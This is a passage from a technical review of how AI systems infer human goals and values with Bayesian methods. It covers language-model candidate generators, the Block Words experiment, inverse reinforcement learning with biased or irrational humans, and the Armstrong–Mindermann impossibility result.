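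Alternatively, the generator only searches for candidates, and the prior comes from somewhere else, such as a table of word frequencies. Each candidate's weight must then include the ratio P(g) / Q(g), so that a goal the generator proposes three times as often as the prior implies gets a third of the weight per copy. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the general method, self-normalised importance sampling, which divides the weights by their total so that they sum to one. The estimates are biased when there are few samples, but they approach the right answer as the number grows, provided that Q gives some probability to every goal that could be true.

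A two-candidate example shows what happens without the correction. An observer watching someone start dinner assigns a prior probability of 0.2 to stew and 0.8 to pasta. The person then chops carrots, which has probability 0.6 if they are making stew and 0.1 if they are making pasta. By Bayes' rule, the probability of stew rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 60%.

Now suppose a generator proposes the candidates. One generator has no information about the carrots and proposes the two dishes equally often. Another is given that information first and proposes stew 60% of the time, which is the exact posterior probability. The table gives the probability of stew after many proposals.

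| Weight of each proposed copy | Generator that has not seen the carrots | Generator that has seen the carrots |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 86% | 90% |
| Prior × likelihood | 60% | 69% |
| Prior × likelihood / proposal probability | 60% | 60% |

The 90% comes from counting the carrots twice. They multiply the odds of stew by 6, from 1:4 to 3:2. The second generator has already made that adjustment, so multiplying by the likelihood repeats it and raises the odds to 9:1. Longer records make the error much worse. Ten actions that each favour one goal by 2:1 should give odds of about 1,000:1, but an observer who counts them twice gets about 1,000,000:1. In the middle row, the first generator gives the right answer only because it happens to propose both dishes equally often.

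If the observer can calculate the prior, a simpler remedy is to delete duplicates and weight each distinct candidate by its prior times its likelihood. This produces 60% in both columns, because the observer is then using Bayes' rule on an ordinary finite list. If the generator has to serve as the prior, the designer should leave out of its input any behaviour that the likelihood will count, but can safely include earlier behaviour.

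Dividing by Q(g) is harder when a generator can reach the same goal in several ways. The generator in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* first picks a tower of blocks and then completes it to a word. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide by the probability of the word given the chosen tower, and state that this gives the right weight on average. This is true only if every tower could lead to the word. Suppose the generator picks "ink" half the time and completes it to "pink" in 40% of those cases, and its other tower can't become "pink". The true Q is 0.2, but the method divides by 0.4 and gives "pink" half the weight it should have. The result is therefore still partly biased by which towers the generator prefers.

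### Guessing a word from stacked blocks

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in this way, using a game called Block Words. One hundred people watched animations of an agent stacking lettered blocks and tried to guess the word it was spelling. The answer could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, so each of the 16 scenarios had between 145 and 807 possible words. The animation paused at several points so that participants could add or remove guesses. The researchers treated a participant's current guesses as equally probable, so someone with four guesses counted as giving each a probability of 25%.

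In some scenarios, completing the visible letters was enough. In others, the agent's moves ruled out tempting completions, as with "pink". A third group used garden paths, where the first moves suggested one word but only cleared the way for another. The last group used longer or less common words, such as "chump".

The comparison included an exact model that applied Bayes' rule to every possible word, the generator alone, and the particle filter with 2 to 50 candidates. The exact model and the filter took their prior from word frequencies and used a Boltzmann choice model for an agent with limited planning.

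Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how well each model matched people by adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each word and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions that share half their probability score 0.33. The filter scored 0.33 to 0.36, the exact model 0.31, and the generator alone 0.30 to 0.32. Two random halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other.

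The filter matched people best, but by a small margin, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had tuned the models on the same human responses. They also excluded 139 of the 800 responses because the participants added guesses without ever removing any, which the researchers took as a failure to follow the instructions. They may be right, but a person who doesn't filter would also behave this way, so the exclusion could favour the filter.

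People's mistakes are more persuasive evidence. In one garden-path scenario, both people and the filter held on to "atom" and "custom", which the early moves had suggested. In the "chump" scenario, the moves made "jump" and "hump" look likely, and most people did not think of "chump" until the last of 12 steps. A filter with two candidates missed it too, while the exact model gave it a substantial probability at step 10.

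The exact model started with a low prior for "chump", which evidence could raise, but the filter could not weigh the word at all until the generator proposed it. If each proposal has a 1% chance of producing a word, the word has only an 18% chance of appearing within 10 steps with two proposals per step, and a 99% chance with 50.

The filter was also much faster than the exact model. The table shows results for a quick planner and a more careful one.

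| Method | Seconds per action | Average probability given to the true word | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, quick planner | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Exact, careful planner | 37.95 | 0.186 | 0 |
| Filter, 2 candidates, quick planner | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Filter, 20 candidates, careful planner | 2.14 | 0.204 | 0.080 |
| Generator alone, 20 candidates | 0.001 | 0.147 | 0.052 |

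Surprisingly, the approximation beats the exact calculation, perhaps because this measure rewards overconfidence. An observer who is rightly 60% sure of one word and 40% sure of another assigns the true word a probability of 0.52 on average, but would average 0.60 by always claiming certainty about the first. A filter with few candidates spreads its probability over fewer words, so it can score higher without better probability estimates.

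The experiment also showed that raw word frequencies were a poor model of people's priors. The prior that best fitted their guesses was much flatter, with a word 10,000 times as common in text being only about 10 times as probable. People evidently expected a wider range of words in a game than in everyday writing. Language models also learn from text, so the goals they produce most readily may not be the ones people most often have.

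### Programs as candidates

A dictionary made the exact comparison possible in Block Words by listing the candidate goals. No such list exists for most human goals, so researchers increasingly use language models to propose candidates.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a method that gives a language model a record of a person's behaviour and asks for 30 short computer programs that could have produced it, such as "move left until you reach a wall, then move right". Each program predicts one action in each situation. The likelihood gives that action a probability of 1 − epsilon and divides epsilon equally among the others, so one wrong prediction does not eliminate a program. ROTE replaces programs that predict nothing correctly and takes a weighted average of the predictions of the rest.

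The published algorithm counts the record twice, which makes its weights too confident. It sets each program's prior to the language model's probability for the program's text given the record, then multiplies by the likelihood of that same record. Jha and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed whether they averaged over 1, 10 or 30 programs, as one would expect if a single program usually held nearly all the weight. A designer could correct the double counting by also computing the language model's probability for the program without the record, then using that as P and the probability with the record as Q.

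The prior also favours short programs, because the probability of a text is a product with one factor for each word or piece of a word. If each factor is 0.9, adding 100 more divides the prior by about 38,000. With epsilon at 0.1 and six possible actions, that penalty is nearly as large as the penalty for three wrong predictions. Jha and colleagues defend a preference for short programs on general grounds of simplicity, but the strength of the preference here depends partly on coding style.

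They compared ROTE with asking a language model directly for the next action, and with AutoToM, which uses a language model to suggest goals and beliefs and then applies Bayes' rule. The table shows each method's best accuracy across three language models and, for ROTE, four versions of the procedure.

| Behaviour to predict | ROTE | Asking directly | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in a grid, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
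| People in the same grid, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| A simulated household robot's next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% |

Guessing at random would score 17% in the grid, so the other two methods learned almost nothing about the people. Jha and colleagues report that ROTE predicted people's next actions as well as other people did. However, they asked the people in the grid to act out ten scripts, which suits a method that looks for scripts. Human predictors were still better on tasks with a clear purpose, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

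Programs have a further limitation for value learning. A program may predict that someone will walk to the kitchen at noon without indicating whether they enjoy cooking or would rather have lunch delivered.

### Goals from conversation

Goals written in ordinary language are easier for people to check. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses such goals to extend assistance games, in which a system helps a person whose goal it must infer. Earlier versions usually assume one fixed goal from a known set. In the paper's open-universe assistance games, the person has a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and later add "no dairy". The reward is the number of current goals that the system satisfies.

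Exact inference is impossible in this setting, so Ma and colleagues built an approximate method called GOOD. After each round of conversation, a language model proposes new sets of goals and removes implausible ones. In one version, it then compares the remaining sets in pairs. The more plausible set gets two win points and the other gets two loss points, while a tie counts as a win for both or a loss for both. GOOD treats the fraction of a set's points that are win points as the mean of a Beta distribution, and acts on sets with a high mean and a low variance.

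This procedure doesn't separate the prior from the likelihood, because the language model judges overall plausibility. A designer who knows that the model's prior is wrong has no separate term to correct. The variance is also misleading, because it shrinks with more comparisons even if the person has said nothing more. A set that wins three comparisons out of four has a standard deviation of 0.14, and one that wins 12 out of 16 has 0.08.

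Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among the candidates, pairwise comparison chose it every time, while simpler prompts chose it 56 to 63% of the time. When a language model generated the candidates, the right answer could be missing, and better ranking could not help in those cases. Pairwise comparison scored 33% with these generated candidates, and the alternatives scored between 27 and 37%.

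In the main tests, GOOD helped simulated users with grocery shopping, household tasks and coding. At least one version matched or beat systems that relied on the conversation history or a summary, at a slightly higher cost. This is a lenient standard, because Ma and colleagues tried several versions. Language models did most of the scoring, but their ratings agreed closely with human ratings on a subset of the shopping and household tasks. An earlier version of the work, *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, reports that GOOD beat a system without explicit goal tracking in shopping and household tasks.

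### Goals for a robot arm

In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and the robot tries to help. A language model reads a description of the scene and a list of goals already completed or rejected, then proposes what the person might want next, such as opening the oven. Each goal's starting weight is its share of the proposals, so the language model defines the prior.

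The joystick provides the evidence. At each update, the system multiplies a goal's weight by exp(beta × (similarity + 1)). The similarity is 1 if the person is pushing in the direction the robot would move for that goal, and −1 if they are pushing the opposite way. With beta at 1, one update multiplies the odds of a goal with similarity 1 over a goal with similarity −1 by 7.4. Joystick readings taken moments apart are nearly identical, so treating each as new evidence is another form of double counting. Fu and colleagues limit the effect by capping every weight at 95%.

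They also need to decide how many proposals to collect. They estimate the probability that the next proposal will repeat a goal already seen:

coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed exactly once) / (number of proposals).

The system stops when coverage reaches 95% and in practice drops goals that appeared only once. This keeps the set small but removes unusual goals. A goal that the language model proposes 3% of the time has only a 12% chance of appearing at least twice in 20 proposals. As printed, the rule could also stop the system after two identical proposals, because coverage would then be 100%. A designer should therefore set a minimum number of proposals.

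In a study with 12 people, 11 preferred this method to steering alone and to two other assistance systems. With it, everyone succeeded by the third attempt on tasks for which the robot started with no relevant skills. A system that used a pretrained robot policy succeeded about 67% of the time, even though users told it their goal aloud. Compared with steering alone, the method had similar success rates and completion times, but people spent less time on the controls. The study used ordinary tabletop tasks, where common-sense guesses about goals should work well.

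### What language models expect people to want

Common-sense guesses can still differ systematically from what people choose. Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 176 people and GPT-4o to invent ways to pass the time in a room with a given set of objects. Mental and artistic activities made up 74% of the model's ideas. Relaxation and household activities made up 5% of the model's ideas and 32% of people's. When another person was in the room, 58% of people's ideas involved more than one player, and the model suggested far fewer of these. Giving the model each participant's values and thinking style did not remove the differences.

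The odds that an idea was a household or relaxation goal were about nine times as high for people as for GPT-4o. An observer who used GPT-4o as the prior would therefore need evidence favouring such a goal by 9 to 1 to reach the odds at which an observer with the human figures would start. A designer who had the human figures could instead reweight the proposals, as with the flat-roofed houses, giving each household or relaxation goal a weight of 6.4.

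*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 175 people chose which of six potions to learn to brew in a game. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most models either repeated one solution they had found or performed poorly, and runs of the same model varied little. Asking models to reason step by step or to act as student participants helped only slightly. If a generator of candidate values repeats itself like this, more samples will add few new candidates.

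Prompting may make the candidate values more varied. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Much of the similarity arose because the answers responded to the same prompt. Some remained after a fairer comparison, but changing the prompt reliably increased diversity. More diverse proposals make unusual goals easier to find, but they don't by themselves bring the prior closer to what people want.

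Because models change quickly, a designer should measure the prior of the model in use. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) describes iterated learning, a method from psychology. In the breakfast example, the designer would show the model five mornings and ask how often this person chooses tea. The designer would then simulate five new mornings from the answer, show those to the model, and repeat. If each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior, the answers eventually follow its prior. They may not if the model always gives its best estimate, so the designer has to check how the model answers before trusting the result.

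### How far behaviour corrects the generator

Behaviour can often correct a poor prior over the goals that the generator proposes. Four actions that each favour a household goal by 2 to 1 give combined odds of 16 to 1, more than enough to outweigh GPT-4o's ninefold bias. But this works only if the behaviour distinguishes between the goals and the system uses the evidence properly.

Language models don't always do the second part well. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested models on hundreds of planning problems from four domains, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. For each problem, they gave the models some or all of an agent's actions and a list of possible goals that always included the true one. They compared the models with a conventional method that counts how many of the actions necessary for each goal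 have already occurred.

| Method | Accuracy with 10% of actions | Accuracy with all actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| Counting necessary actions | 45% | 99% |

GPT-4o did almost no better after seeing the rest of the actions, so more observations would not have shifted its prior. GPT-OSS looks strong at the start partly because of how answers were scored. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place, and GPT-OSS named about five goals on average when it had seen only a few actions.

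A designer can leave the updating to a separate program. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) use a language model to list the possible goals. They give each goal the same prior probability and calculate the posterior with a conventional planner. This matched human judgements better than having the language model infer the goal directly from the same written description. The language model still affects the prior through its choice of which goals to list. If it lists three kinds of tea and one coffee, the prior probability of tea is 75%.

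No method of updating can raise the probability of a goal that the generator never proposes. Proposing again after each action gives the generator more chances, which is how people eventually found "chump". In the meantime, a wrong candidate can look nearly certain, as it can on a fixed list. As a partial safeguard, the robot arm stops helping and returns full control if the person pushes away from the direction of every proposed goal, but this doesn't happen until the person's movements conflict with all the candidates. Someone who picks up a sponge to wipe the window moves at first just like someone about to wash a plate, so the robot will help with the plate, with high confidence, until the person turns towards the window.

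## Setting the prior over values and over human error together

Most of the calculations so far used a fixed model of how the person chooses, usually the Boltzmann model with beta at 1. A designer rarely knows how reliably a real person chooses or what kinds of mistakes they make. The observer then has to use one record of behaviour to infer both what the person values and how they turn those values into actions.

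### Strong preferences or careful choices

Doubling every reward while halving beta leaves every Boltzmann choice probability unchanged. The economists' model has the same trade-off because Rawat and Rust write its choice probabilities in terms of Q divided by sigma, where sigma is the scale of the hidden influences on each choice.

Someone who takes tea on 95% of mornings therefore reveals only that beta × d is about 3, where d is again the extra reward of tea over coffee. They may like tea a little more and choose carefully (d = 1, beta = 3), or like it much more and choose carelessly (d = 6, beta = 0.5).

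A prior on beta is thus also a prior on how strongly people care. Suppose the designer gives log d and log beta independent normal priors centred on 0, so that a typical value of each is 1. Once the record has fixed the product at 3, the expected value of log d is

log 3 × (variance of log d) / (variance of log d + variance of log beta).

| Variance of log beta, compared with log d | Median d | Median beta |
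|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Equal | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Nine times | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The more certain the designer is about beta, the more of the behaviour the observer attributes to strong preferences. If the designer fixes beta at 1, the observer attributes all of the behaviour to strong preferences. Observing more breakfasts would let the observer estimate the product of beta and preference strength more precisely, but it would not change how the observer divides that product between the two.

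The division does not change the best plan for one person, because doubling all their rewards leaves the same plan best. It matters when a system has to weigh two people's preferences. Suppose a household can make only one pot, and one member takes tea on 95% of mornings while the other takes coffee on 73%. If both have a beta of 1, tea is worth 3 more than coffee to the first person, and coffee is worth only 1 more than tea to the second, so tea gives the higher total. If the second person is half asleep at breakfast and has a beta of 0.25, coffee is worth 4 more to them, and the system should make coffee.

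Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put a gamma prior on beta, which is a distribution over positive numbers. The posterior on the reward function then uses a likelihood averaged over beta:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × the average over beta of P(D | R, beta).

Their first algorithm repeatedly draws a reward function and a beta from their priors, computes the resulting policy, and accepts or rejects the pair. The draws already follow the prior, so the acceptance step should compare only likelihoods. The printed version also divides by the prior density, which cancels everything about the prior except its support. They also note that a designer could replace the Boltzmann form with a prior on how far the person's policy falls short of the best one.

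### Opposite values behind the same behaviour

A gamma prior still assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn without this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows the person's policy perfectly and tries to infer the planner and reward function that produced it.

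At least three pairs fit a person who always takes tea.

| Planner | Reward function | What a system acting on it would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best option | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea |
| Chooses the worst option | Tea −1, coffee 0 | Coffee |
| Returns "tea" whatever the rewards are | Zero for both | Either |

Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy is enough. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

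This ambiguity is harder to resolve than the ambiguity that remains when the observer knows the choice model. Watching the person in a second environment can reduce the latter, but it can't distinguish someone who minimises −R from someone who maximises R, because they act identically in every environment.

The potential harm is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem from 2017 to show that, whatever policy a system follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. If each drink is worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss from serving the wrong one is 2. A system that chooses by coin toss has an expected loss of at most 1, and no system can guarantee less.

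### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

A natural response is that people who hate tea and always choose the worst option are a needlessly complicated explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The argument has four steps:

1. Running a pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
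2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One such pair is the planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere. Another is a planner that looks only at the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. A third reverses the signs of both parts of the second.
3. These degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the simplest pair that fits.
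4. Reversing the signs of both parts of any pair also takes very little code, so the intended pair and its exact opposite have almost the same complexity.

Under the second degenerate pair, every mistake a person makes counts as something they value. Its reward function is the same as the centroid that Lazzati and Metelli derived for optimal behaviour.

Steps 3 and 4 hold for any programming language in which the basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. An artificial language could give the intended pair a one-character name and so avoid the result.

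Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the intended pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. An accurate planner would have to record, for example, how much an irrelevant number influences what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. If the intended pair needs 100 more bits than a degenerate one, and the prior halves the probability for each extra bit, the odds against it start at about 10^30 to 1. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, so no demonstration can change those odds.

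Step 4 is the stronger objection to relying on simplicity because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. The opposite of the true explanation is about as simple as the true explanation itself.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as program length still leaves degenerate pairs near the minimum complexity. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs above, but a designer could mix them to build others that meet the requirement.

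### Assumptions that break the tie

This shows that the observer needs some assumption that it cannot get from the behaviour, not that people's values are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and point out that people must share some, because they often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes.

For a single choice such as breakfast, the planner that chooses the worst option is a Boltzmann chooser with a negative beta. A gamma prior gives negative values no probability, and this assumption breaks the tie. Suppose the designer instead gives a negative beta a 1% probability and treats a preference for tea and a preference for coffee as equally likely. No matter how often the person chooses tea, the probability that they prefer it will never rise above 99%. If the designer gives a negative beta a 50% probability, the probability that the person prefers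 tea will stay at 50%.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about this result, compares the problem with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful in practice. Rival explanations of why someone drinks tea at breakfast would likewise be equally useful to a system that only had to predict the person's breakfasts. A system that serves breakfast has to distinguish between them, because the right breakfast depends on which explanation is true.

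Asking people what they prefer helps if the designer can say how their statements relate to their values. Suppose 90% of people truthfully report which drink they prefer, independently of how they choose at breakfast. If someone's habits give odds of 99 to 1 that they prefer tea, hearing them say so raises the odds to 891 to 1. The 90% is another normative assumption. Speech is also behaviour, so a planner that reverses everything would reverse what the person says too. Even sincere answers can be unstable, since the order of the questions can change how people describe their values.

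The observer could also look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a strong hand, whose opponent Bob is betting confidently. She might want to win money and think, from the odds, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that his hand is stronger. She would call his bet in either case. If she were a program, the observer could read her code to see whether she was relying on the odds or on Bob's confidence. This works only if the observer knows what the variables in the code stand for, and nobody can yet read a human brain that way.

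A more practical source of evidence is a task where the designer already knows what the person wants. Suppose the tea drinker also plays a game in which one option is worth 1 more to them than the other, and they choose it 88% of the time. Their beta in the game is 2. If beta is also 2 at breakfast, d is 1.5. The game would also reveal whether beta is negative, because the person would then usually choose the worse option.

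Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis servers that used this approach to infer beliefs. The researchers could reasonably assume that a server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward known, and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer from each server's choices of where to serve how the server thought those choices affected the chance of winning.

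### Learning people's biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In their motivating example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who explains this as a weakness for short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. Since any assumed bias could be wrong, they trained a neural network to learn the planner itself.

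The experiments used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator on 14-by-14 grids. Six always chose the option they calculated to be best, but five of these had a bias in their calculations. Overconfident demonstrators, for example, overestimated the probability of a move's most likely result. The other six made the same calculations but chose with Boltzmann noise. The first method learned the planner from 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The second method had no known rewards. It started with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies.

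The table shows the reward a system earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The "exact planner" calculates optimal behaviour without a network.

| Demonstrator | Exact planner, assumes optimal | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Learned from known rewards | Learned from near-optimal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1 | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
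| Overconfident | 97.5 | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Optimal, with noise | 8.7 | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 8.7 | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 71.9 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Both assumptions helped, and both learned planners did better on average than the networks with an assumed planner. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network outweighs the gain from learning biases. The first two rows support this, but the averages don't, because the exact planner failed badly when the demonstrators were noisy. The table doesn't include an exact planner with Boltzmann noise, which would have been a fairer comparison.

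Their most telling result came from removing the near-optimal start, so that the network learned the planner and rewards together with neither assumption. This version earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward, yet it was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do on new grids. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. A designer who judged the methods by their predictions would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about values, much as one would expect from the impossibility theorem.

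The experiment assumes that each demonstrator plans the same way on every grid. Real people probably have different biases in different tasks, and few will provide thousands of examples. Schwarzer and colleagues later reported near-ceiling results on this benchmark with Supervised Reward Inference, which also needs known rewards.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Without thousands of examples, a designer can choose a small family of plausible mistakes and put a prior on each. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe a person by five unknowns: their utilities (rewards), their beliefs about the world, their type of time preference, how steeply they discount the future, and how noisy their choices are. They use independent uniform priors over bounded ranges and update all five together.

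Their main bias is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + k × t. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which is discounted to $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days, at about $3.44 versus $3.23. A person who discounts this way will therefore make plans and later abandon them, such as planning to wait for the $110 but taking the $100 when day 30 arrives.

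Suppose someone sets out to eat at a vegetarian café worth 15 to them, and their route passes a donut shop worth 8.

| Moment | Value of the donut shop | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 / (1 + 3) = 2.0 | 15 / (1 + 5) = 2.5 |
| Two steps later, next to the shop | 8 / (1 + 1) = 4.0 | 15 / (1 + 3) = 3.75 |

A "naive" person doesn't foresee the change, walks towards the café and ends up eating donuts. A "sophisticated" person foresees it and may take a longer route that avoids the shop. If that route takes six steps, the café is still worth 15 / 7 ≈ 2.1 at the start, slightly more than the donuts. An observer who ignores temptation would see the naive person eating donuts every day and conclude that they prefer donuts.

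In one test, the person ate at the donut shop twice and took the long way round to the café once. The model assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, and this probability rose when the prior made very noisy choices less likely. A model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the café visit only as noise.

Evans and colleagues then showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% (±7 points) said the person preferred the café. This is only weak support for the model, because the margin of error includes an even split and the share of people who choose an answer is a different quantity from the probability each person assigns to it.

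Their other experiments are more convincing. In one, 120 people rated explanations for a single walk, knowing that the walker had usually chosen the café before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In another, participants without that background wrote their own explanations, and the three most common were also the model's top three. In this case, false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation. Some participants suggested that the walker had been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

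A prior on the walker's beliefs can affect inferences about their values. If the walker believed the noodle shop was open, the route is evidence that they like noodles. If they knew it was closed, the route contains no information about whether they like noodles, so the posterior stays equal to the prior.

Agreement with human judges shows that the model shares people's normative assumptions, but not that those assumptions are correct. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for future work.

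### How well the person understands the world

A person can also be wrong about what their actions will do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) set out the problem of jointly estimating the person's rewards, their beliefs about how the environment responds, and how it really responds.

The cook whose faulty pot burns half the stews shows why this is hard. Suppose the cook still starts a stew on 69% of evenings, which means that the Q-value of starting one is 1.8, as it was with the reliable pot. If q is the cook's own estimate of the chance of burning, and m is the value of the meal, then

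0.9 × (1 − q) × m = 1.8.

The choices fit equally well whether the cook knows the true risk and values the meal at 4, or thinks the risk is 10% and values it at only 2.2.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a prior that favours accurate beliefs:

P(beliefs) ∝ exp(lambda × sum over recorded steps of log P_person(s′ | s, a)).

P_person is the probability that the person's model of the world gives to what actually happened next. Lambda is the designer's confidence that this model is accurate. Suppose the record contains ten stews, five of them burnt. The prior favours the cook who knows the risk over the optimistic one by 165 to 1 when lambda is 1, but by only 1.7 to 1 when lambda is 0.1. At the lower value, the prior on the value of the meal could easily determine which cook is more probable.

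This prior is unusual because it depends on the recorded outcomes, so it grows stronger as the record gets longer. At a lambda of 1, it treats the person's beliefs as if they had been fitted to the same record the observer has. That suits an expert with long experience of the task but may be wrong for a beginner.

Wei and colleagues mainly wanted policies that work well when learned from a limited dataset. They show that a high lambda amounts to planning against the worst plausible behaviour of the environment in situations the data don't cover. On simulated robots, their algorithms outperformed the best earlier methods for learning from recorded data. This is good evidence that the policies work, but weaker evidence that the method would recover a person's mistaken beliefs, because a high lambda, the favourable setting, assumes that the person has very few.

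### Limits on planning

People also simplify their plans. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of someone crossing a city who chooses between walking and taking a taxi, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle. An observer who assumes that people consider every possible route might conclude that this person likes sitting in taxis. In the paper's model, the person makes a Boltzmann choice among familiar routines as well as single actions, and the observer sums over all the sequences of routines that could have produced the observed actions.

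The method predicted the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game of navigating between Wikipedia pages by their links, much better than standard Bayesian IRL did. In a simulated taxi task, it still outperformed standard Bayesian IRL when the observer had only a vague prior over which routines the driver knew. The number of possible sequences can grow exponentially with the size of the task, which limits the method to small problems.

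*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, puts a prior on how far ahead a person looks. Before each stretch of activity, the simulated person examines a random number of possible situations, drawn from a negative binomial distribution, and then acts on the best partial plan found. The person stops examining situations after feeling like stopping r times, and q is the probability of wanting to carry on after each situation. With r at 2 and q at 0.95, the person examines 38 situations on average.

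A model of this kind can infer a goal from a plan that fails. In one example, a player wants a blue gem behind locked doors and uses the only key at hand to get closer, without noticing that two other keys are needed first. The gem is now out of reach, so methods that assume people can always achieve their goals would rule it out as the player's goal. The planning model still identifies it, because a person who looked only a few steps ahead would have made this mistake.

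### What happens when the choice model is wrong

Each of these models describes a few mistakes, and real people make many others. How much this matters depends on what the designer wants from the inferred rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that an observer who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour cannot tolerate any error in that assumption, while one who assumes Boltzmann choices can tolerate many kinds and still find the right optimal policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the Boltzmann observer finds them exactly when the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often.

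The 2024 work also considers whether the observer ranks all policies correctly, which is a stricter standard than identifying the best one. The Boltzmann model meets this standard if beta is wrong, even if the error depends on the person's rewards, but it fails for every other kind of error.

Suppose tea is worth 3, coffee 2 and juice 0, and a person chooses the best drink 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A Boltzmann observer correctly infers that tea is best, by a margin of log 18, or about 2.9, but wrongly infers that coffee and juice are equally good. A system that uses these inferred values will serve tea when it is available, but when it isn't, the system may serve juice even though the person would prefer coffee.

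The economists' version of exponential choice can also lead a Boltzmann observer to infer the wrong optimal policy. In this version, people allow for their own future randomness, so they may choose another action more often than the one that would be best if all their later choices were perfect.

No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose the hungry person's discount factor is 0.5 but the observer assumes it is 0.9. If the person cooks on 69% of evenings, the stew is worth 3.6 to them, but the observer infers 2. Given a choice between a stew that is ready now and another meal worth 3, the observer would wrongly pick the other meal for them.

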